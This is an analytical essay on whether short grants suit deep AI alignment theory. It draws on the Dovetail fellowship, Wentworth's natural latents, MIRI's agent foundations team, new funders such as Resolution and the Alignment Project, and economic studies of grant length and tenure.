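Time is the most direct test of depth, since deep work by definition takes more than about a year to reach a checkable result. But work can also take long because the researcher is slow, and start dates are often vague. Habryka (2019) describes a $30,000 grant to Daniel Demski, who planned to spend the first few months finishing a joint paper on decision theory. The paper grew out of discussions at a summer programme in 2018, so counting from the grant would leave out more than a year.

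A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but those assumptions may not hold for real AI systems. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave David Reber $3,273 to build a working version of a cautious agent that other researchers had designed in theory, with mathematical guarantees about its behaviour. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the grant, suspected that the guarantees would fail once someone built the agent with deep learning.

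Results that build on a lot of earlier work tend to be deep, but the grantee may not have done the slow part. Cifuentes's extension of the world-model theorem is an example.

Use by others is good evidence that a result matters, but it can take years to appear, and it depends on how many people work on the subject. *Natural abstractions*, a page in the same online review as *Theory*, estimates that one to ten full-time equivalents work on that topic, so a good theory there might have almost no users.

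### The Dovetail fellowship, 2024 to 2025

The best-documented case is a fellowship that Alex Altair ran with a $60,000 grant from the LTFF. In September 2024 he advertised for people to work on agent foundations with him for three months, at $25 an hour and about 20 hours a week. According to his *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), fourteen people applied, and he interviewed four and accepted three. A fourth fellow joined automatically from a project he had led at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. He rejected some applicants because their mathematics was too weak and others because they were too advanced for him to help.

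Half-time work at that rate comes to $26,000 a year, which Altair thought was close to a graduate student's pay. Three of the four fellows were students. Dovetail's *Contributors* lists undergraduates at Harvard and the University of São Paulo and a master's student at Imperial College London. The fourth, Alfred Harwood, had a doctorate in physics. This mix fits the idea that short, modest funding favours people with few obligations, but it also partly reflects Altair's selection, since he ruled out people further on in their careers.

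By mid-February 2025 the fellows had worked about 1,000 hours for about $24,000. They had produced no papers, but had written four explainers of existing research, two posts with small original results, and two opinion posts with ideas they had not yet expressed mathematically.

One of the explainers and one of the original results concern the Good Regulator Theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. For example, someone might look at the weather each morning and pick clothes to feel equally warm every day. The weather is the system, the choice of clothes is the regulator, and how warm the person feels is the output. Conant and Ashby considered a regulator good if it made the output as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. They proved that the simplest such regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. They called it a model of the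 system in this rather thin sense.

In the original theorem, the regulator sees the system perfectly. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* covers a regulator with imperfect knowledge, such as someone who has to dress after hearing an unreliable forecast. The author finished the proof during the fellowship by adapting definitions more than 50 years old. The work is shallow when measured by time, and readers can check it quickly. Under the companion explainer, *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, commenters argued about whether the theorem applies to devices that keep reacting to their own effects, such as thermostats.

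Researchers elsewhere were also still working on the old good regulator theorem. *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) redefines what it means to have a model, because many artificial agents do their tasks with no apparent model inside them. Its result is more ambitious than the fellowship's modest one. Three of its four authors had institutional posts and one was independent.

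Altair attributed the lack of papers to the fellows not yet having results worth publishing. He had seen other three-month projects lead to papers, but most of them were based on an experiment. A team can train a small model in that time and write up what happened, even if the result is unexpected. Other quick projects were led by people such as professors, who could split off a small piece of a larger programme. He thought researchers in agent foundations seemed to need more than three months to make any progress they could communicate.

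He also suspected that the problem was partly "a skill issue on my part", because he could think of researchers who had produced similar results in three months. The four fellows each had a different project, and he could not keep up with the technical details of them all. He had encouraged them to write explainers, which helped them learn but took time away from new results. He admitted that he had not produced a result himself in three years of research. He did not take the grant as proof of his ability, since he had watched other people win funding repeatedly without, in his view, using it well.

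The accounts support Altair's doubt that the funding was to blame. He had spent about $28,000, less than half the grant, on the fellows' pay, a website ($2,600), graphic design ($800), copy-editing ($240) and a set of talks ($200). The fellows had worked fewer hours than he had planned, and he used the remaining money to extend the fellowship by four months without having to ask the LTFF for a renewal. So he had chosen the three-month limit himself, partly to test whether he and the fellows worked well together.

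He still wanted longer funding and hoped to hire people full-time for at least a year. Dovetail (2025) later advertised places that could last that long, funded by a grant from ARIA.

### How much of a grant is left after onboarding

Altair concluded from the fellowship and the earlier camp project that newcomers need about three months to learn the subject. A newcomer on a T-month grant therefore has T − 3 months for research. The table also assumes that they apply for more money two months before the grant ends, to leave time for a decision.

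| Funding | Months of research | Share of the funded time | Research done when the next application is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 3-month grant | 0 | 0% | None |
| One 6-month grant | 3 | 50% | 1 month |
| One 12-month grant | 9 | 75% | 7 months |
| Two 6-month grants, same subject | 9 | 75% | 7 months |
| Two 6-month grants, new subject each time | 6 | 50% | 4 months, 1 of them on the new subject |

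If a six-month grant is renewed for another six months, the researcher gets as much research time as on a single year-long grant, provided that they stay with the same subject and have no gap in funding, because they only have to learn the subject once. But they have to convince the funder to renew with one month of research. The funder will learn a lot from that application about how fast the researcher picks things up, but very little about whether they can produce new theory.

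Onboarding also makes it more expensive to try out new people. At $60,000 a year, a six-month grant costs $30,000. A newcomer who spends three of those months onboarding does only three months of research, at $10,000 a month. If the funder renews the grant, the next six months cost $5,000 a month. A funder who keeps replacing grantees therefore pays twice as much per month of research, which counts against the trial system unless the new people are much better than the old ones.

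The three-month figure is only a rough guide. Altair's fellows averaged about 240 hours each, or six weeks of full-time work. If hours matter more than calendar time, a full-time newcomer might need only six weeks, and a six-month grant would leave four and a half months for research. But Altair thought people got less out of each extra hour on a big abstract problem beyond about 20 hours a week. If that is also true of learning the subject, full-time study would save less time. His estimates also varied, since he wrote when advertising the fellowship that the camp participants had taken about six weeks to get up to speed, but recalled in the retrospective that it had taken most of the three months.

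Onboarding time also depends on background and choice of project. Cifuentes, a later Dovetail fellow, had a paper at about the time he would have finished his reading by Altair's estimate. Onboarding is probably shorter for someone who extends a well-defined theorem than for someone who first has to find the open questions.

### Six years on natural abstractions

John Wentworth's research is the clearest example of deep work funded partly by several short grants. He studies the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that different minds will settle on much the same concepts. According to *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he hopes a better understanding of agency and abstraction will let researchers read an AI's internal concepts, find a good goal among them and make the AI pursue it.

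| Date | LTFF grant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | $30,000 to build a theory of abstraction | |
| 2020 | | *Alignment By Default*, an argument that a trained model might learn human concepts without special effort |
| Spring 2021 | $35,000 to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis | |
| 2021 | | The Telephone Theorem |
| September 2022 | $180,000 for a year on applications | |
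| Late 2023 | | Natural latents, with David Lorell |
| September 2025 | | A paper on natural latents with full proofs |

The Telephone Theorem is roughly that information can travel a long way, or last a long time, only if something approximately conserves it. Molecules in a box of gas collide so often that an observer soon loses track of them individually. But the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box stay the same, so any mind trying to predict the gas will end up relying on those quantities.

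*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this idea into a condition for translating between minds. In the paper's setup, two people, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about data in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the states of two distant chunks of gas. Each person explains the data with a hidden quantity, or latent, and the two latents may be completely different. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his turns out to be.

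The guarantee depends on two properties that a latent Λ can have. It mediates between the parts if they are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

It is redundant if either part is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties "natural". The temperature of a gas is an example. One can measure it in either chunk, and once it is known, the positions of molecules in one chunk give no further information about the other.

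Alice's and Bob's latents must both mediate, since each has to explain how the parts are related. If Alice's latent is also redundant, Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine its value. Once Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and two equal quantities can be independent only if neither varies. Alice's latent, which equals both, is therefore fixed as well.

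The redundancy condition cannot be weakened. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially mediates between the two parts. For Alice's latent to be a function of his in both cases, she must be able to compute it from either part alone, which is what redundancy requires.

Exact natural latents are rare in practice, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved approximate versions of their theorems. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, takes the median result, and repeats the process with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two medians differ only about 2% of the time, so the median is almost redundant. Wentworth said the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics was that it didn't handle approximation.

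Natural latents came four years after the first grant, and the paper almost six years after it. The core of the proof is a few lines long, so most of that time evidently went into finding the right definitions. A funder who judged progress by the length or difficulty of the proofs would have missed that work.

Some of the time went on projects that failed. From late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months building an image editor meant to let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network. It did not work well, and they later called it a pretty major mistake because they had learned so little from it. They spent several more weeks applying the theory to fluids and had nothing notable to report. A newcomer who made the same mistake on a six-month grant would probably have had nothing to put in a renewal application.

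Wentworth's reputation gave him more freedom. Hubinger, who evaluated the 2021 grant, was excited by the project but wrote that he would have supported Wentworth anyway. He thought researchers with a good record should have "a sort of tenure" so that they could follow ideas others did not find promising. But the grant was less than five months' worth of the $90,000 that Wentworth expected to make that year, so he must have had other income. The three LTFF grants total $245,000, or about $42,000 for each year between the first grant and the paper.

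Others have taken some interest in the theory. The Dovetail fellows read Wentworth's posts on natural latents together, and *Natural abstractions* lists related work by other researchers, including a theory of concepts called condensation. Not everyone thinks the results are important. One reviewer, who had studied Wentworth's earlier technical ideas on the subject, thought his intuitions were good but the ideas were oversold. A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) thought he had generalized too quickly from a few examples, and that natural latents lumped together things as different as a particular tree and the concept of a tree.

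Wentworth says there is a long way to go. In the update, he describes natural latents as a foothold, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. They can help identify which variables belong in a high-level description of a system, but don't help much with finding the laws connecting them. For a gas, they might identify temperature and volume without showing how pressure depends on them. By the end of 2025, he and Lorell were looking for the next foothold and did not yet know what it would look like.

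### Kosoy and Turner

Vanessa Kosoy has pursued her learning-theoretic agenda for at least as long, and was still posting links to papers in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report lists a $100,000 grant for it, and she received the same amount in 2023. Other people have used her work too. One newcomer received a grant to study infra-Bayesianism, which is part of her agenda.

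This work is deep by all four tests, but it is a poor example of what short grants can do, because the 2023 grant ran for two years and covered only half of her stipend. Someone with that much support can spend months on definitions before producing any results.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019 grant decision* (2019) lists Alexander Turner's first grant from the fund, $30,000 for work on a "limited" version of agent foundations. He was a doctoral student at the time, so the fund was not his only support. Later grants paid for work on power-seeking and side effects. His power-seeking theorems describe when an AI system's best strategy is to keep its options open. By 2023 he had stopped this theoretical work and moved on to shard theory and trained models.

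Turner produced his best-known theorems while he was on small grants, and his largest grant came after he had changed direction. These dates don't fit well with the idea that he gave up hard mathematics because the grants were too short. He did not stop because the money ran out, though the grants may have influenced him in other ways.

Richard Möhn comes closer to that description, but he worked mostly on software and experiments, so his exit reveals little about theory.

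### Problem, form or speed

These cases show little sign that short grants changed which problems researchers chose. Altair advertised questions he expected to take longer than three months, and he mostly let the fellows work on what interested them. Wentworth and Kosoy each kept to one subject through several grants. Manso's model predicts more caution, except from people who already prefer new methods, and these researchers may be such people. A theorist who gave up a hard problem because of a short grant would be difficult to spot, because nobody would know what the problem had been.

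The grants probably had more effect on the form of the work. Wentworth got his first one partly because he posted often on the Alignment Forum and well-known researchers replied to him there. In 2021, the LTFF gave a third grant to Tegan McCaslin, who studied AI forecasting. Her evaluator warned that independent researchers can drift away from what their field needs and go without feedback, and advised posting more unfinished work. Theorists who want a renewal have the same reason to write posts and leave careful papers for later. Natural latents first appeared in late 2023, and the paper came out almost two years later.

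But funding is only part of the reason. Altair thinks researchers around LessWrong publish in academic venues far too rarely, which he considers a mistake in their culture. No funder had asked his fellows for explainers; they wrote them because he believed writing was a good way to learn.

The clearest drawback of short grants is that they slow research down, at least for newcomers, who can lose half of a six-month grant to onboarding. For experienced theorists, a colleague may matter more than a longer grant. Wentworth estimated that working with Lorell made him about three times as productive. If that is roughly right, a funder could have gained more by paying for a second person than by doubling the length of the first person's grant.

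Wentworth is a well-known example because his work led to natural latents, but counting successes cannot show how often short grants lead to deep work. The LTFF's 2019 reports are a fairer starting point. That year the fund gave $30,000 each to at least four people for theory: Turner in April, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel in August, and Wentworth and Demski in November. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report, Gietelink Oldenziel planned to study self-reference using category theory and related branches of mathematics. Someone could trace what all four produced, including any work that led nowhere, and who paid them afterwards. Four people would still be too few for a reliable success rate, and their results could not show what they would have done on the same problem with five years of salary.

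## How salaried and longer-funded alignment theory compares

Groups that pay salaries or fund people for longer can be compared only roughly with short grants, because they mostly choose people who have already succeeded. If such a group produces better theory, the reason could be the funding or the people. Daniel Murfet, for example, gave up a tenured university post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, an alignment research group. We would learn little about the effect of short grants by comparing his output with that of a newcomer on a six-month stipend.

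The comparison is fairer when the same people have worked under both arrangements. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ended its agent foundations team, and several of its salaried theorists had to look for grants.

### MIRI's agent foundations team

MIRI turned to technical research in 2013. Its theorists were employees but largely chose their own problems, so they had both a salary and much of the freedom that Wentworth valued.

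In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The method treats the probabilities as market prices, and the researchers proved that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits against these prices while risking only a limited loss.

Garrabrant's finite factored sets, from 2021, are a way to work out from data which of two variables came first. Suppose a sender transmits 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, and noise flips one symbol in ten. An observer sees many pairs of symbols, X and Y, without knowing which was sent. Let Z record whether the two differ. If X was sent, Z is independent of X, because noise flips 0s and 1s equally often. But Z depends on Y, since the symbols differ in about 31% of the cases where Y is 0 and in under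 3% of those where Y is 1.

Garrabrant gives each variable a history, the smallest set of independent factors that determines its value. If the independence of X and Z in the data is no coincidence, their histories share no factors. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history must also be in Y's or Z's. Since X and Z share none, all of X's factors are in Y's history, which is Garrabrant's definition of X coming before Y. The correlation between X and Y alone could not have determined the order.

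As with natural latents, this argument is short once the definitions are in place. It is hard to say how long the definitions took to find, because MIRI kept much of its research private in those years. Its salaried employees could work this way because they did not need public posts to win a renewal. Abram Demski, another member of the team (not the Daniel Demski who received an LTFF grant in 2019), came to think that secret research is much slower because it lacks feedback, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

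### Why the team ended

MIRI (2024) announced that the team would leave at the end of June 2024 to work independently. Two senior figures, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had set up and backed the team, but as AI advanced, both became more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered changing the team's focus, or acting as fiscal sponsor for a separate group with its own funds, but decided to part ways.

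MIRI does not seem to have made the decision for lack of money, since it still had about two years of reserves at the end of the year (MIRI 2024). A MIRI employee said in a comment that the leadership no longer had enough hope in agent foundations to support it, although the employee thought it was good that the work existed. So these salaries ended for much the same reason that a funder declines to renew a grant.

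The salaries lasted longer than a short grant would have. In December 2020 Soares wrote that a separate research programme, begun in 2017, had "largely failed", but MIRI kept supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022 while it looked for better plans. A theorist on six-month grants could have lost their income within months of a funder becoming that pessimistic.

Losing a job also takes time. Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that discussions about the team's future, followed by grant applications and a job search, had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year. A theorist who loses half a year this way once a decade loses 5% of their working time. Someone on six-month grants would lose as much by spending a little over a week on each renewal. Wentworth needed only about a day for an application, so the paperwork is probably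 a smaller problem than not knowing whether to plan beyond the next six months.

### The same theorists without salaries

Demski asked readers for monthly donations through Patreon, which he preferred to regularly justifying his work in grant applications. He did not expect it to become his main income. The highest level was initially $50 a month, and a reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at that level to earn a salary. He added a $500 level and somebody promptly signed up, but he would need ten donors at that level to earn even $60,000 a year.

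He later received funding through Manifund. According to *Understanding Trust project update*, he led a project with four mentees in spring 2025, and two of them became co-authors of a paper he had drafted the year before.

Some of his former colleagues sought money through AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network. According to a later comment under the MIRI (2024) newsletter, AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for several of them but received only relatively small sums, and individuals were still applying separately. Longterm Wiki's list of the fund's grants includes $79,000 to AFFINE for work on algorithm design. Demski's MATS mentor profile, *Abram Demski*, lists AFFINE as his affiliation.

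Sam Eisenstat, who developed condensation, a theory of concepts, also left MIRI. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round*, his project could have received $70,000 if the round had been $5 million larger, and $130,000 if it had been $10 million larger. Evaluators evidently thought his work could use more money than the round provided.

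Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has served as an evaluator for the fund three times, wants donors to support proven individuals without conditions. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025), he argued that people who must keep justifying their work choose less ambitious projects, and he suggested also rewarding them for past work. He lives on unconditional support himself and says his blog exists because of it. Unlike a blogger, though, a theorist usually can't show readers something every week.

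After losing his salary, Demski planned to keep working on what he calls tiling agents rather than move to easier problems. This is the study of when a system that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe. It is hard because the system must trust a successor at least as intelligent as itself, whose actions it cannot predict in detail. He also meant to publish more, but he wanted that anyway after years of secrecy. His case supports the earlier finding that funding affects the form of the work more than the choice of problem, although a theorist with his reputation has less to fear from a renewal decision than a newcomer does.

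### Resolution

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving made a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new nonprofit that launched under the name Sequent. Of that, $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. The remaining $108 million is about three times what the LTFF paid out in its lifetime. Resolution went from the first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks, only about two weeks longer than the LTFF's median response time for requests thousands of times smaller.

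Resolution's founders come from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, leads the research. Resolution wants the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, five to ten times the number of people in the active agent-foundations groups counted in 2025.

Much of Resolution's theory will be about training. It would like to prove that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if training has enough time and data. It doesn't expect to prove this for neural networks as they are, so the theorems will make assumptions about training. One danger arises in debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Debate could have a safe equilibrium, in which neither system gains by changing its strategy, but practical training might never reach it. Learning theorists could study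 which equilibria training does reach, and experimenters could try to bring real training closer to the assumptions.

Resolution lists agent foundations under game theory, one of its five broad areas of interest. It will start with only some of the five, depending on which research directors join, and each director will have considerable freedom over hiring and research direction. Resolution thinks some ideas from long-term agendas could improve oversight of existing language models. A theorist with a result that might help with such oversight has a better chance of a job than one still looking for the right definition of an agent.

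Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers rather than people who still need substantial mentorship. It accepts that this may reduce opportunities for newcomers, partly because it will compete for the few experienced people who could have started other groups. It has asked for ideas on how the field could create something like postdoctoral posts for young researchers with their own agendas. It will pay its researchers well above what nonprofits and universities offer.

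Independents might still benefit from a small budget that Resolution intends to spend on good alignment research elsewhere and on infrastructure the field shares. Resolution has not announced the amount or said whether individuals can apply. Even 1% of the $108 million would pay for 45 grants of $24,000, the median for the LTFF theory grants counted earlier. That total would be one and a half times what the LTFF spent on all 19 of those grants.

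### Whether automation would shorten the work

Resolution is betting that AI systems can do a large part of the research. It cites the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and AI's recent disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Resolution expects theory to help people supervise automated research, because they can check an idea against both proofs and experiments before relying on it.

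If this works, funders might need to pay a theorist for less time per result. Suppose a fraction f of a project goes on proofs and experiments, and AI makes that part k times faster. The project then takes

(1 − f) + f/k

of its original time. A six-year project that spends half its time on proofs and experiments would take 3.3 years if AI did them ten times faster. Even if AI did them instantly, the project would fall below one year only if they had originally taken more than five-sixths of the time.

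That fraction was probably much smaller in Garrabrant's and Wentworth's theories, because the core arguments are short and the definitions were hard to find. Resolution also suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. According to the paper, AI systems could eventually acquire this judgement but don't yet have as much of it as the best researchers. It describes as uncertain whether automation will work in time, since mistakes of judgement can be very hard to catch.

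Automation should help sooner with extensions of existing theorems, such as Cifuentes's. That would make some shallow work even shorter, so a theorist could do more of it on a six-month grant. But funders could also learn less about an applicant from a trial, because a theorem is weaker evidence if an AI system can prove it in an afternoon. They would have to judge whether the applicant chose a question worth asking, which is harder after only six months.

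Independents may also have poorer access to these tools. Resolution expects AI companies to withhold some of their best models for long periods, and to share them only with organizations that have strong security. Resolution can spread the cost of that security over dozens of staff, which a person working alone can't do.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a group of governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5% of applications succeeded, compared with 37.4% at the LTFF in 2022 and early 2023. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from the British science ministry, puts the winners in eight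 countries and the total fund at £27 million. That averages about £450,000 per project, within the usual range of £50,000 to £1 million.

These grants were much larger than the LTFF's but not necessarily much longer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects UK AISI funds itself, and 6 to 24 months for the programme in general. The money could support a doctoral student's work on a project, but not a whole four-year PhD. Much of the extra money can go on several salaries, computing and overheads, so a £450,000 grant does not necessarily fund one theorist for many years.

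The terms also suit people with savings or an employer. The programme normally pays monthly, after the work is done, and only if the recipient reports on agreed milestones. If a project can't be completed, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. Manso's model predicts that such terms will make researchers more cautious, although a sympathetic sponsor could accept a new definition or a failed proof as a milestone.

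UK AISI required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with a host organization for the length of the grant, but it invited people without an employer to apply and said it would usually pair them with an organization to receive and manage the money. A host could in principle solve some of the visa and payroll problems that independents face. UK AISI had no preference between teams and individuals, but it wanted evidence that applicants had already delivered work in the field. Its grants did not cover training, whereas several of the LTFF's theory grants paid people to learn.

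It is unclear whether anyone without an employer won. The three projects UK AISI described in its announcement came from established institutions: LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio; economists at Yale and MIT; and researchers at Stanford. UK AISI also publishes a list of winners, but an independent researcher could be hard to spot there, because the funders sign the agreement with the host and pay it.

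The programme explicitly included mathematical theory. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists complexity theory, game theory, information theory and cryptography among the subjects, and UK AISI had no preference between theory and experiments. The economists, for example, are studying how rules, incentives and an AI system's memory could help control its behaviour. The programme has not published how much of the money went to theory, but a tenth would be about $3.6 million, five times what the LTFF spent on the 19 theory grants.

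Theorists can't count on a second round of Alignment Project grants. In February 2026 the UK government promised one for that summer, but by August applications had closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Several members of the team that ran the first round had left for Resolution, though UK AISI has not given this as the reason. It still expects to offer other academic grants.

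### Dovetail with government money

Dovetail is much closer to what the LTFF used to support. With its ARIA grant, it advertised about four to six places in 2025, paid at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year. Each place lasted ten weeks and could be extended to a full year. The places were open to anyone from keen undergraduates to postdocs, and Dovetail paid shortlisted applicants £200 to write a proposal.

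Dovetail estimated that onboarding takes about six weeks, which would leave a newcomer four weeks for research in a ten-week fellowship and 46 in a year. Dovetail expected results to take longer than ten weeks, so it asked fellows only for a write-up at the end. Those who stayed for a year would contribute to group outputs about every three months. The first ten weeks are therefore a trial, as at the LTFF, but Dovetail works with the fellows and so can judge them on more than a finished result.

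The clearest result so far is Cifuentes's extension of the world-model theorem. In its advertisement, Dovetail had suggested adapting that theorem, and had also listed an open problem about natural latents and a 25-year-old result on information and control. A good mentor can save a newcomer months by choosing a problem that is ready to solve. But Cifuentes is only one fellow, his result came unusually quickly, and he might have done as well on his own grant with the same advice.

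In its 2025 advertisement, Altair preferred people in the UK. In the next one, *Research Fellowship (2026)*, it required applicants to live and be eligible to work there, so the students from Harvard and the University of São Paulo in its first fellowship would probably have had to move to Britain before applying. The new fellowship was also ten weeks long and was due to start by June 2026, so its results are likely to take longer to appear.

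### Who the larger money reaches

| Source of money | Length of support | Newcomers who still need training | People without an employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF theory grants, 2022–23 | Usually six months | Yes | Yes |
| Resolution, from 2026 | A salaried job | No | Can apply for jobs, while access to its grants is unclear |
| Alignment Project, 2025 round | 6 to 24 months recommended in general | No | Yes, usually through a host |
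| Dovetail, 2025 | Ten weeks, sometimes a year | Yes | Yes, with a preference for the UK |
| Dovetail, 2026 | Ten weeks | Yes | Yes, if they live and can work in the UK |

Established theorists seem to gain most from the new money, since they can now apply for well-paid jobs and have the track record that the Alignment Project wanted. Some of them once lived on short grants, so the money may reach people whom small funders discovered. It would then complement those earlier trial grants, as Gleave hoped.

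But much of the money goes to people who never needed a small funder. The Alignment Project was designed to attract researchers from other fields, including professors with secure jobs. OpenAI calls such work "independent" because it is done outside the big AI companies, but most of it has an institution behind it. This funding brings in expertise that the LTFF's typical applicant did not have, but it does little for someone who wants to leave a programming job and spend six months finding out whether they are good at theory.

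The research questions also differ somewhat. Resolution and the Alignment Project both welcome mathematics, but they look for a connection to how people will train or control AI systems. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for tangible outputs and a plan for using the findings. Vanessa Kosoy's theory of learning agents is probably easier to present in those terms than finite factored sets. Neither funder excludes agent foundations, and Resolution's directors could choose to build a group around it, but the former MIRI theorists were still raising much smaller amounts.

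Theorists at large institutions can lose their support too. Resolution is starting with Coefficient Giving as its only funder, and MIRI's theorists lost their jobs although MIRI had money in reserve. But MIRI had given them years to find good definitions before it lost hope. A newcomer outside Britain with an abstract question and no published work has little chance of getting years of support from any of these programmes, and would still have to start with a small funder such as Manifund, Lightcone Commons or the Transformative AI Fund.

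## Studies of grant length and job security in other sciences

Alignment theory has too few people to measure how the length of a grant affects their work. Other sciences have thousands of researchers with long publication records, and economists have studied these researchers to see whether longer support leads to bolder research and whether breaks in funding drive people away.

The most convincing study would give out real grants of randomly chosen lengths and follow the recipients for years. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) explain that they did not try this because it would have cost too much. The median grant at the universities they studied was $300,000 over three years. Natural experiments are also rare, because most funders offer similar grants and hardly any grants last longer than six years. The evidence therefore comes from comparing people whom funders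 or universities had already selected, and from a survey about hypothetical grants.

### Longer grants and risk-taking

The best-known evidence for long grants comes from American biomedicine. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, supports leading scientists for years at a time and tolerates failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder, gives smaller and shorter grants with more conditions. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared elite scientists on the two kinds of funding. HHMI-funded scientists wrote more highly cited papers and more papers with little impact, and they were more likely to change the direction of their research. Scientists who take more risks would produce this pattern, and Manso's theoretical model predicts it.

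The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from grant length. Myers and Tham point out that HHMI researchers also had more money and fewer restrictions. HHMI may also be good at choosing people who are about to try something new. It has since lengthened its grants from five years to seven because it believes stable support encourages risk-taking.

Myers and Tham asked American professors about hypothetical grants to separate the effects of a grant's length from those of its size. They emailed a random half of the professors at about 150 large research universities in 2022 and 2023, and 4,175 active researchers answered. Each read about a grant with a random size, between $100,000 and $2 million, and a random length, between two and ten years. Respondents then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make from a list of five. The list included taking on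 riskier projects, working faster and moving into less familiar subjects.

Extending grants from two years to ten reduced the share of professors who chose to work faster. The drop was about nine percentage points, compared with an overall average share of 36%. On average, grant length had no clear effect on risk-taking, but doubling it raised the willingness to take risks by about seven percentage points more among professors with tenure (a permanent post) than among those without.

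Larger grants mainly led professors to expand projects they already had. Smaller ones seemed to push them towards new directions, but this result was no longer statistically significant after Myers and Tham corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. They describe all these effects as small. In practice, funders seldom change a grant's size or length by more than 15% to 30%, and a change of that size would shift professors' choices by only one or two percentage points.

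The main weakness is that professors were predicting how they would use hypothetical grants. Only 3.3% of those emailed completed the survey, although their grants and publication records were similar to those of the professors who did not. Where Myers and Tham could check salaries against public records, most respondents had reported theirs fairly accurately, but this does not show that they could predict how much risk they would take with a ten-year grant.

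The survey also asked how much money professors would give up for more time. Myers and Tham modelled the value of a grant as

A^γ × D^(1 − γ),

where A is the total amount, D is the duration, and γ is the weight that researchers put on money. They estimated γ at about 0.77. A professor would then accept about 19% less money in total for a grant that lasted twice as long. Preferences varied between researchers, and Myers and Tham concluded that the design of a grant probably matters more for who applies than for how the winners work. This supports the idea that grant length has a selection effect, though they measured what people preferred and did not observe who applied.

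### What researchers do with security

American professors on the tenure track have a fixed number of years to prove themselves, after which the university either lets them go or gives them a job for life. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 people in 15 disciplines who won tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after. Publication rates rose steeply before tenure and typically peaked the year before it. They then stayed high in laboratory sciences but fell in mathematics, economics, sociology, political science and business, though very few people stopped publishing altogether.

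About two-thirds of professors also took up at least one new topic after tenure, while nearly all kept at least one old one. Their papers after tenure more often combined earlier research in unusual ways, which Tripodi and colleagues used as a measure of novelty. But a smaller share of those papers ranked in the top 5% by citations, and a professor's most cited paper tended to come before tenure.

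So professors did more novel work when they were secure, but they were more productive and wrote their most cited work under deadline pressure. This is some evidence against the view that deadlines produce only safe, minor papers. But the deadline was several years away for most of that time, so the result does not show that a six-month deadline would have the same benefit.

Mathematicians may have published less after tenure because they worked less or because they chose harder problems. A count of papers can't show which, since someone who spends five years on a difficult proof looks the same as someone who has lost interest. Laboratory scientists can keep publishing through their students and postdocs, which mathematicians do much less.

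Tripodi and colleagues make a good case that tenure affects the number of papers researchers publish. The break in output came at tenure whether people were six or fourteen years past their doctorate, and similar researchers outside the tenure system showed no such break. The case is weaker for novelty, which rose without an obvious jump at tenure and might have risen anyway. The sample also includes only people who won tenure, so it leaves out anyone who took a big risk early, failed and lost their job. The study therefore can't show how much such risks harm careers.

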